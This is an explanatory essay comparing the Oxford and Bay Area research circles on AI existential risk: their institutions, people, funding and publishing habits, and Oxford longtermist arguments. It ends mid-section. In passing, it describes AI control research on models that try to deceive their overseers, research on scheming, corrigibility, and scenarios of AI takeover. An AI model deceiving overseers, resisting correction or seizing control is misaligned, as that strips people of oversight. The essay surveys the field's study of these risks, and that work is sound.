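# How Oxford and Bay Area thinking about AI risk differ

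## Who is meant by Oxford and the Bay Area

Two overlapping circles of researchers did much of the early thinking about whether AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. One formed in Oxford, at first among philosophers and later also among people who study government and international politics. The other formed in Berkeley and San Francisco around a small non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and an online forum, LessWrong. It later took in a large charitable funder and the safety staff of AI companies. Both circles have roughly the same worry, that people will build AI systems far more capable than themselves ("superintelligence") and lose control of what happens next. They disagree about how likely that is, how to study it and what to do about it.

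### Four terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or anything else that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Many people who use the term would apply it even if humans survived for a million years, well fed and cared for by machines, but could never again run their own affairs. Much of this usage comes from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. Two of its members, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, tied the concept to the expected value of the future instead of to extinction alone, as Sandberg recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024).

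Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Solving it would not settle who gets to build such systems, or what happens when a malicious person owns one that obeys perfectly. Those questions belong to AI governance, the study and design of the institutions, laws and agreements under which people build and use AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) groups most of its research under four headings: how developers can act responsibly, how governments can regulate them, what countries can do together, and how access to computing power affects outcomes.

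P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People use the term loosely, so a figure means little without its definition. Suppose someone puts 10% on AI killing everyone and a further 15% on humans surviving but permanently losing all say over the future. This person would answer 10% if asked about extinction and 25% if asked about existential catastrophe. The figure also depends on whether it is conditional on superintelligence arriving. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, can truthfully report 50% with that condition or 30% without it, leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems.

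### Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had just made a very large gift to the university. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. The focus gradually shifted to AI. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012 to work on technical AI safety. At its peak, shortly before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff. These details come from Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 and warns readers that he writes as an insider.

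Governance came later. FHI's researchers had come to think that safe AI might be technically possible and still go wrong in the hands of the companies and states deploying it. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, joined in 2017 to set up a programme on the subject. It grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, GovAI. (Its founding date depends on what one counts. GovAI gives 2018 for the centre itself and 2017 for the Oxford programme before it. The director's note in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) speaks of ten years, which fits only a still earlier research group, at Yale, from 2016. So even this Oxford institution has a root in Connecticut.)

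Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that, according to Bostrom, the official reason was that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. The faculty and the institute also disagreed over what counts as good work.

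The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018, was a more conventional neighbour. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists did global priorities research, the academic study of which problems an impartial altruist should put first. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director, and the economist Eva Vivalt, in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, credits her with building an academic community around the subject. GPI published steadily in peer-reviewed journals, and Ough could still point to it as proof that an unusual institute could survive under the same faculty, but it closed at the end of July 2025. The history on GPI's website gives no reason, and the public record on GPI doesn't support explaining both closures as Oxford losing patience.

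Forethought, the youngest of the Oxford organisations, has never been part of the university. It began in mid-2024 as a group for macrostrategy, the study of how present actions connect to humanity's long-term outcomes. Its launch announcement, *Forethought*, names Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar as co-founders. MacAskill had earlier helped to found GPI and, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill*, was an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford before joining. Older references to "Forethought" may mean the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, an earlier body that gave the new group its operational start.

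A good part of the Oxford circle is now in London. GovAI, an offshoot of FHI, moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in April 2025 and ran its first fellowship in Washington later that year. It finished 2025 with 40 full-time staff, counting visiting positions, which makes it about as big as FHI ever was. Forethought is still based in Oxford and is funded by private individuals, according to its *About us* page, but researchers can choose between the Oxford office and one in Berkeley, inside the shared workspace Constellation, according to its *Careers* page.

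The university still works on the subject. The Oxford Martin School, founded with James Martin's money, houses an AI Governance Initiative. Its co-director Robert Trager also leads GovAI's work on international governance, according to the acknowledgments in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Ord works on AI governance at the same school.

### The Bay Area

"The Bay Area" covers at least four groups, and some of the sharpest quarrels in the field run between them.

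MIRI is the oldest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had come to see aligning such an AI with human values as a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It took its present name in 2013. Much of its best-known research is in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed reasoners are and how they should make decisions. Around 2022, according to MIRI (2025), its main focus moved from technical research to warning the public about the race to superintelligence. It now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved alignment.

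This report groups LessWrong with MIRI because Yudkowsky's writing shaped both. LessWrong is a forum as much about reasoning well as about AI, and its regulars are known as rationalists. Its origins are partly in Oxford, since it grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI helped start in November 2006.

Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, takes a different approach. It runs experiments on existing AI models, as do several similar groups such as METR, which measures how much AI systems can do on their own. Redwood is best known for its research on AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to deceive the people in charge of it. Researchers can study this without first settling what an ideal reasoner is or whether today's models resemble one.

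The third group is the AI staff of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and which took shape among Oxford philosophers before it spread to California. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a severe criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Four years later the organisation made AI risk an official focus, and it has since put more than $530 million into the cause, according to Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*. (Justen works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, and says so.)

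That money reached both circles. FHI received £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though much of the second grant went unspent because the faculty limited hiring. MIRI had received over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants to GPI, worth about £2.4 million together, and the funder's successor was among GovAI's donors in 2025.

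The last group is the safety staff at the companies that build the most capable systems, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco. Seven senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership to take safety seriously enough. Justen treats attitudes to Anthropic as the clearest sign of a split within AI safety. Many around Yudkowsky consider it hypocritical, as one more company racing towards the disaster it warns about, while many around Open Philanthropy see it as a cautious developer that can do safety research on frontier models, push competitors into better commitments and raise the alarm from inside. The second camp has closer ties to Anthropic, since Moskovitz was an early investor and Karnofsky joined its staff in January 2025. Some of Anthropic's own safety researchers have written openly about their doubts over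 working there.

### Loose labels

The place names are therefore only shorthand. "Oxford circle" means researchers who worked at FHI, GPI, GovAI or Forethought, or whose thinking those institutes shaped, wherever they live today. "Bay Area circle" means AI risk researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco, in any of the four groups. MIRI is part of the Bay Area circle but often disagrees with the rest of it.

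The definitions have to be loose because people change jobs. Bostrom left Oxford University in 2024 and now runs the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which his *Curriculum Vitae* lists as his own foundation. Jan Leike did alignment research at FHI, later headed alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Dafoe, the founder of GovAI, now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, outside both places. Dewey went from FHI to Open Philanthropy, where he was one of three people whose judgments lay behind a grant to MIRI, according to Open Philanthropy's page on the grant. Another of the three, Nick Beckstead, had co-written an FHI report in 2014.

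Luke Muehlhauser is even harder to place. He ran MIRI in the early 2010s and wrote an article with Bostrom on why the world needs "Friendly AI". He later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. The mixing predates the institutes, since Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sandberg had all belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, in the 1990s.

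If Oxford and the Bay Area have persistently disagreed about AI risk, something other than their institutions must have persisted. Oxford's two university institutes have both closed, and institutions that survive can change their aims. MIRI has existed continuously since 2000, but its goal has shifted from hastening superintelligence, to making it safe, to getting everyone to stop building it. FHI spent its first years mostly on human enhancement.

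The terms are more usable if they refer to people and their habits of thought, including which questions they take up first, what they accept as a good argument, and whom they train and write with. Some of these habits outlast an institute. In June 2026, less than a year after GPI closed, MacAskill published a paper on risk-averse AIs with Elliott Thornley, another former GPI researcher. Forethought describes its style as similar to FHI's, but in the same sentence it also names Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which Davidson came from. When a habit has two sources like this, finding it at an organisation in Oxford is weak evidence that it is an Oxford habit. An individual's views can also be hard to attribute. Leike has worked on alignment at FHI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may hold a view because of any of the three, or none of them.

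## Three readings of the difference

Researchers at Oxford and at MIRI disagree, and there are three possible explanations. Perhaps two intellectual traditions grew up separately and happened to arrive at the same topic. Perhaps there is one network whose members specialise, and outsiders mistake the specialising for disagreement. Or the disagreement may be real but wrongly described as one between Oxford and the Bay Area, because MIRI disagrees with most of its neighbours in Berkeley about as much as it disagrees with Oxford. All three could be partly true, since a network can divide its labour and still contain one member whom nobody else agrees with. But they predict different things, so they can be checked.

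### Two independent traditions

The case for this reading starts with each side's original goal. Around 1998 Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He wrote that people were suffering, that the planet would probably not last, and that the singularity would solve these problems. The singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people take over the work of making progress. In a passage that Justen quotes, Yudkowsky called reaching it his "Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he had a technical agenda for designing a benevolent system, *Creating Friendly AI*, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. So MIRI inherited a builder's questions about what goals such a machine would have, what it would do once it could improve itself, and what people have to get right before they switch it on.

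FHI was founded to ask which subjects matter most for humanity's future, and AI was one candidate among several. According to Sandberg, FHI always regarded its work as a form of applied ethics, and for years it shared offices with an Oxford centre for practical ethics. Bostrom's first progress report, in April 2006, described an "opportunistic research agenda" of taking up questions that were open to analysis and where new insight would help humanity most. That agenda allowed FHI to drop topics, as it did with human enhancement around 2010, when the likely impact of enhancement over the coming years had begun to look minor next to that of catastrophic risks and AI. FHI could in principle have dropped AI the same way, whereas MIRI could hardly have done so without becoming a different organisation.

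If the two traditions are independent, their disagreements should extend to premises and methods. Suppose a philosopher at GPI and a researcher at MIRI both study how a rational agent should make decisions. If this reading is right, each will reject the other's starting point and won't recognise the other's results as progress. Ignoring each other isn't enough to show independence, because two people who work on different topics may agree about everything.

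The first reading is weakest in its use of the word "independent". Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been on the same mailing list in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky spoke at the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). A decade later, their arguments were still hard to separate. Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher on FHI's AI governance team, looked at the written case for existential accidents, meaning disasters that happen because an AI system doesn't behave as its makers intended. According to FHI's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he found Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays and very little else. He thought these arguments, which came from Oxford and Berkeley together, had received too little scrutiny given how much people had staked on them. A defender of the first reading has to say either that the traditions diverged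 later or that Bostrom and Yudkowsky reached similar conclusions for different reasons.

### One network that divides the work

FHI's account of itself fits the second reading much better. Sandberg describes its usual approach as noticing a neglected topic, developing it in the "sheltered FHI greenhouse", showing that progress was possible, attracting good people to it, and then letting it go and starting on the next one. On this view, FHI was meant to pass its topics on to other organisations, so it was a success if someone in Berkeley ended up doing the work.

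Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew, is the obvious example, and FHI used it for research as well as outreach. In a post there, Bostrom proposed that people acting under moral uncertainty (being unsure which moral theory is right) treat the theories as parties in an imaginary parliament. Two FHI researchers developed the idea into a technical report in 2021.

Something similar happened with the basic arguments about AI. FHI, in Sandberg's words, "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community". His examples are two claims that Bostrom and Armstrong put into journal articles in 2012 and 2013. The orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would still have reason to do some of the same dangerous things,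 such as gathering resources. In 2015 Armstrong and three MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky, wrote a paper on corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Armstrong had already published an FHI report on a related idea, making an AI indifferent to certain facts about the world. This is roughly what a division of labour would look like, though a few joint projects don't show that it was the normal arrangement.

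Outsiders tend to go further and see a single culture. In the main academic study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The communities came together through an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The study covers four places where the community reproduces itself: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

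It opens with an imagined student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a tech company, and spends evenings reading safety papers online. This student encounters Bostrom's book and a Californian forum as parts of one education, and may never learn that anyone considers them rivals.

Other outside writers take a similarly broad view. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask what defines AI safety and treat it as one field with common habits of thought and speech. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* takes up the description by Ahmed and her colleagues and finds the same fear in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned of machines coming to dominate people. If the fear does go back to Wiener, the central worry is older than both the Oxford and Bay Area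 circles.

I'd expect any study at this distance to find one community, so the finding is weaker evidence than it looks.

Ahmed and her colleagues compare AI safety with AI ethics, the research on harms that AI systems already cause, and a dispute between Oxford and MIRI is easy to miss in that comparison. Still, their claim about shared methods directly contradicts the first reading.

Insiders have argued about the same thing. Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its own power, whatever the motive. In the discussion, someone suggested narrowing the charge to the Bay Area. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that even this was too broad, because Lightcone and MIRI were very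 separate from Open Philanthropy and from Constellation, the shared Berkeley workspace.

Ngo compared this to a Protestant insisting that Episcopalians and Baptists don't belong in the same category. The differences look much larger to insiders than to everybody else. He proposed settling the matter by asking how fiercely the groups fight and how many policies they share. He thought the infighting was mild compared with the fights between AI safety, AI ethics and the people who want to speed AI up. He also pointed out that most of the groups support AI legislation, efforts to raise awareness of the risk, and research into what goes on inside AI models.

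Habryka thought Ngo was underestimating the hostility. He said he had taken steps, within what seemed reasonable, to get the effective altruism community to shut down or disappear. The foundation that funded Open Philanthropy had ruled out all rationalist community building, so Open Philanthropy could not recommend grants to Lightcone. Another commenter took the analogy literally and said that Anglicans and Baptists are about as different as Protestants get. They differ in how they worship, how they run their churches and whom they raise money from, even if they often want the same laws.

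Groups can share allies, readers and policies without sharing a doctrine. If the strong form of the second reading is right, each side should use the other's results in its own work, and researchers' beliefs shouldn't depend much on which institute employs them. The prediction about beliefs is hard to test because people choose employers they agree with, so some variation between institutes would appear even in a single network. A large gap on a question that both sides have studied for years would be stronger evidence against the reading.

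### A boundary somewhere else

Habryka and Ngo were arguing about a division within Berkeley. Justen describes nearly the same division, between the people around Yudkowsky and those around Open Philanthropy. Effective altruism ties the second group to Oxford, so his division puts much of the Oxford circle and much of the Bay Area in one group, and MIRI and LessWrong in the other.

Others have noticed MIRI's distance too. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an alignment writer admits to finding the strategy baffling, wishes MIRI would try harder to talk to the rest of the alignment community, and offers to do some of the explaining on its behalf. The offer suggests that MIRI and the rest of the community don't understand each other well. Forethought's Berkeley office is a small piece of evidence for the same divide, since it is inside Constellation, which Habryka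 had placed firmly on the opposite side from MIRI.

This reading can be tested on a question where MIRI and Oxford researchers disagree. If the reading is right, people at Redwood, Coefficient Giving and Anthropic should side with Oxford. If they side with MIRI, the difference is between Oxford and the Bay Area after all.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024, gives some initial support to the third reading but only partly fits it. Nine of the 17 experts complained that the field leans too heavily on long theoretical arguments. Two criticised MIRI for relying on idealised models of agents, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, thought that MIRI and some others had been too secretive about their research.

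But the theoretical arguments that bothered those nine came from both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Alex Turner's example of a bad one came from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had warned against using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, arguing that it teaches the system to maximise reward. Turner replied that this may happen with some systems, but the method doesn't make it inevitable. These critics may well have distanced themselves from MIRI, but they hadn't moved towards Bostrom.

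The interviews don't support a much stronger conclusion than that. The interviewer picked people partly for the diversity of their opinions, and nine is a minimum because not every topic was raised with everyone. Nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism, but Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher who was by then at Anthropic, defended its approach. He said that when MIRI did much of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. He now thinks the best work is all empirical. If he is right, part of the apparent disagreement between schools is a difference between research from before and after large language models.

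The real boundary may also be how close people are willing to get to AI companies. Ngo, who has since left OpenAI, resigned from Constellation's online chat and argues that the companies have largely captured "AI safety". This disagreement divides people in Berkeley who agree about much else, and it doesn't closely match whether they prefer MIRI or Oxford.

### Journals, forums and FHI's faculty

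The first reading is easiest to check by comparing methods, because anyone can see where people publish. The popular view is that Oxford does rigorous academic work while the Bay Area writes forum posts.

The part about forums is largely true. Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that to join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and that a job in the field isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they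 were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Speed is the best argument for the forums. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Somebody who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to wait for peer review. Reviews may also be poor, since reviewers are unpaid and some overworked academics hand the task to ChatGPT. Forum discussion is often detailed, quick and in good faith.

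A forum lacks readers who have no stake in its shared assumptions and have to be convinced anyway. LessWrong has at times endorsed claims without much support, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", and established academics who see them may dismiss everything else on the site. Transformer also cites a paper on research into scheming, the study of AI systems that secretly work against their developers. The paper compares this research to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. A small group with overlapping authors and a common worry is open to the same mistake. Transformer finds the same close-knit network in London, so none of this is unique to California.

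GPI is the best example of the academic alternative. It wrote for peer-reviewed journals, and Ough calls it "more academically legible" than FHI. But a philosophy referee mostly checks whether the conclusion follows and whether the paper addresses the obvious objections and adds to existing work. These checks are useful, but they don't test the conclusion by experiment. The interviewees who disliked long abstract arguments might also have disliked many GPI papers.

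FHI does not fit the popular contrast. In its early years it was productive by academic standards. Sandberg reports that it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. This was partly because researchers had to produce work that funders and appointment panels could recognise. According to a LessWrong comment that Sandberg quotes, FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work as a result. The pressure to publish in journals fell once FHI had richer and less demanding donors.

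FHI wanted insight instead. Sandberg says it valued things like good ideas, intellectual honesty and a focus on what is important, and played down things like credentials, mainstream acceptance and "the normal academic game". Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers that appear in prestigious journals and that other people cite, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

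Bostrom and the faculty also wanted different kinds of institution. As Bostrom saw it, the faculty would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and, forty years later, hire a replacement. He wanted to hire quickly, change direction and work with companies. FHI came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers and grew larger than the faculty that housed it. An FHI administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit was offered money to extend a Covid forecasting project to the whole world. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he planned to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

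Nearly all of this comes from FHI's side. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university gave him only a general statement. Some of FHI's own people thought it had brought trouble on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI neglected university politics and several times misjudged how people would react to its messages. The clash of standards was real, but it is hard to separate from disputes over forms, hiring and manners, and it doesn't show that the faculty thought FHI's research was bad.

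In its methods, the later FHI looks more like MIRI than like GPI. It gathered a small group of unusual people, protected them from outside demands and let them pursue the ideas they thought mattered. One member told Sandberg that this intellectual culture had since spread through the rationalist and effective altruist networks. But FHI also made a point of publishing at AI conferences, to persuade sceptical practitioners that AI safety was a real science. Its members also started from different premises. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, argued in 2019 that much safety research wrongly pictured advanced AI as an agent with its own goals, when in many situations a collection of AI services would be enough. His argument challenged the picture in the bestseller by FHI's director as much as it challenged MIRI's. The first reading is most plausible for GPI and MIRI, which published differently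 and shared far less history than MIRI and FHI did.

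## How Oxford researchers rank AI risk among ways to improve the future

Most researchers in the Oxford circle came to AI by asking a broader question, which was what people could do now that would most improve the long-run future. Reducing the risk from AI is one option, along with preventing engineered pandemics, deflecting asteroids, handing out malaria nets and anything else that might do a lot of good. Comparing these options is the work of macrostrategy and global priorities research.

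### Astronomical waste

An early version of the Oxford argument hardly depends on AI. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) points out that stars are burning fuel that a more advanced civilisation could use to support people. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Each could power computers running at 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support around 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century of delay in settling space, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who don't believe in simulated people, Bostrom repeats the calculation with only biological humans, ten billion to a star, and gets a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

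If settling space one second sooner creates ten trillion lives, speeding up technology seems to do more good than almost any charity.

Bostrom then points out that humanity might never settle space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can only cause or prevent delays of years or decades. Suppose the stars stay usable for a billion years. Delaying settlement by ten million years then wastes 1% of the total, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point chance of losing everything. A ten-year delay wastes a hundred-millionth. So slowing technology down by a decade is worth it if it cuts existential risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians can replace "maximise expected utility" with a simpler rule, "Minimize existential risk!"

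The argument makes some ethical assumptions, though fewer than utilitarianism does. It assumes that a person's happiness counts no less when many other happy people exist, and that a life doesn't count for much less because it comes later. These assumptions only need to hold for a significant part of what matters.

The conclusion changes for people who think morality is about making lives go better, and that creating extra happy people does no good in itself. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by perhaps forty years each for the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom puts this harm in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. But he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to share in the resources of space. Given that chance, speed matters as well as safety, because anyone who dies of old age first would miss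 out. He returned to the trade-off between speed and safety in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

(The phrase "astronomical waste" has drifted. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people who cite the paper usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing it badly. Bostrom's title refers to the cost of doing it late.)

Bostrom's rule ranks existential risks first as a category. Ranking AI first among them requires the further claims that AI accounts for a large part of the total risk and that people can reduce the risk from AI.

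### Crucial considerations

Halfway through, Bostrom's paper reverses its practical advice. A donor who stopped reading after the star count would fund faster technology, while one who read on would fund safer technology, even if that meant a long delay. The first donor would be right about the stars and would have overlooked only the chance of failure. Bostrom later called an idea that can cause such a reversal a "crucial consideration", meaning one that would overturn a person's view of where to direct their efforts, where an ordinary consideration would only adjust it.

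There may be more such considerations that nobody has thought of yet. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. Their best option was probably to help science advance, but this wouldn't have occurred to them. They might have backed the spread of Christianity instead, perhaps by force.

If one missing idea can make a project useless or harmful, it's worth spending years looking for such ideas before acting. This helps explain why FHI kept taking up odd topics and dropping them. But the search has no natural end, and it appeals much less to people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

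### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill turned Bostrom's argument into something closer to a comparison of ways to spend money or time. The version of strong longtermism they mainly defend concerns the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career a graduate chooses. They claim that in those decisions, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They count the far future as beginning about a century from now.

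Greaves and MacAskill agree that the effects of present actions often fade, but not when the world is about to settle into one of several states that it will stay in for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest example. A world run by a superintelligence with fixed goals could be another, since software can copy itself and doesn't age. If people can change the odds of ending up in one of these states, the effect lasts as long as the state does.

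Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing malaria nets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To compare this with spending on the far future, they estimate the expected number of future people. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and their low estimate is 10¹⁸. They also use a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes humanity never leaves Earth, never creates digital minds and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. The table shows the good done by $100 of spending, in lives saved or the equivalent.

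| Spending | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI comes first in every column, and in the last column it is the only option that beats malaria nets. But the AI estimates have the weakest evidence. The asteroid estimates can be based on sky surveys and known costs. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. Multiplied together, these figures give a one in 100,000 chance of averting disaster. Greaves and MacAskill intend both guesses to be cautious, and they concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness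 of AI safety work. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain and alignment research nearly hopeless would greatly raise the 0.1% and greatly lower the 1%, so their result could be much higher or much lower.

AI risk also stays important under moral views that would rank asteroids much lower, an advantage the table doesn't show. Preventing extinction is astronomically valuable only if it's good to create happy people who would otherwise never exist, which many philosophers deny. But a takeover by AI, or a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent, could leave a vast population in existence, much of it possibly digital. Even people who see no value in creating extra lives have reason to care how well that population lives.

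Greaves and MacAskill take seriously the objection of fanaticism, which is that it's unreasonable to chase tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. They reply that cyclists sensibly wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that a society spending $1 billion on AI safety has a better chance than that of making the difference. On the same figures, an individual donor's $10,000 has only about a one in ten billion chance, and they admit that the case is less clear at that level.

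Colleagues at GPI also examined how widely longtermism applies. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that it holds for a narrower class of decisions than many of its supporters think. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, note that the standard case for longtermism covers only a small set of risks and choices, and ask whether it extends to areas like economic growth and better institutions. AI can still rank high under a narrow longtermism, as long as it is among the few cases where longtermism holds.

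### Cluelessness

Every action has consequences that nobody can foresee. A trip to the shops holds up other drivers for a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born, and one of their descendants may be a tyrant. If consequences matter and people can have no idea which of two actions will turn out better, it's hard to see how they could choose well. Greaves points out that this problem is as bad for other plausible moral theories as it is for utilitarianism, because they all give consequences some weight.

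In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) thinks that cases like the trip to the shops don't pose a problem. There is no more reason to expect a tyrant if someone goes than if they stay at home, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. She calls this simple cluelessness.

Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with, because there are specific reasons to expect large long-run effects in different directions and nobody knows how to weigh them. Funding safety research at an AI company could make its models safer, but it could also make them reliable enough to sell, which would bring in investment and speed up the AI race. Unlike the unknown effects of a shopping trip, these possibilities don't cancel out, because each has its own evidence and mechanism, and someone has to judge which is stronger.

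*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a reply in the same journal, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

Five years after Greaves's paper, she and MacAskill answered several forms of the worry. One is that their probabilities are arbitrary. They ask how pessimistic someone would have to be for malaria nets to do more good than AI spending. If there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion reduces that chance by only 0.001% of itself, then $100 of AI spending does as much good as saving 0.001 lives. Nets would then be better, but Greaves and MacAskill find this combination of estimates unreasonable. Another is that a rational person should use a range of probabilities instead of precise ones. They doubt that any reasonable range includes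 numbers that low, though they're less sure of this.

I don't think this answers the problem of complex cluelessness. Their test case is an intervention that does very little good, whereas complex cluelessness includes not knowing whether an intervention does good or harm. If the reasonable range of probabilities includes some on which funding safety research makes catastrophe more likely, the expected benefit ranges from negative to positive, and the size of the future magnifies both extremes. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That may well be right, but it's a judgment about AI companies and research that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

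### Survival and flourishing

Up to this point, Oxford and MIRI could agree that preventing catastrophe comes first. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written at Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that preventing catastrophe may not be the top priority. Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell co-wrote parts of the series.

MacAskill measures the value of the future on a scale. Extinction is 0. The best feasible future is 1, where "best feasible" means as good as the luckiest one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. Two numbers then determine how good the future is in expectation:

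- S, for surviving, is the probability that nothing happens this century to lock in a future worth roughly nothing. Extinction would do that, and so would a takeover by an AI that fills the universe with worthless things.
- F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense.

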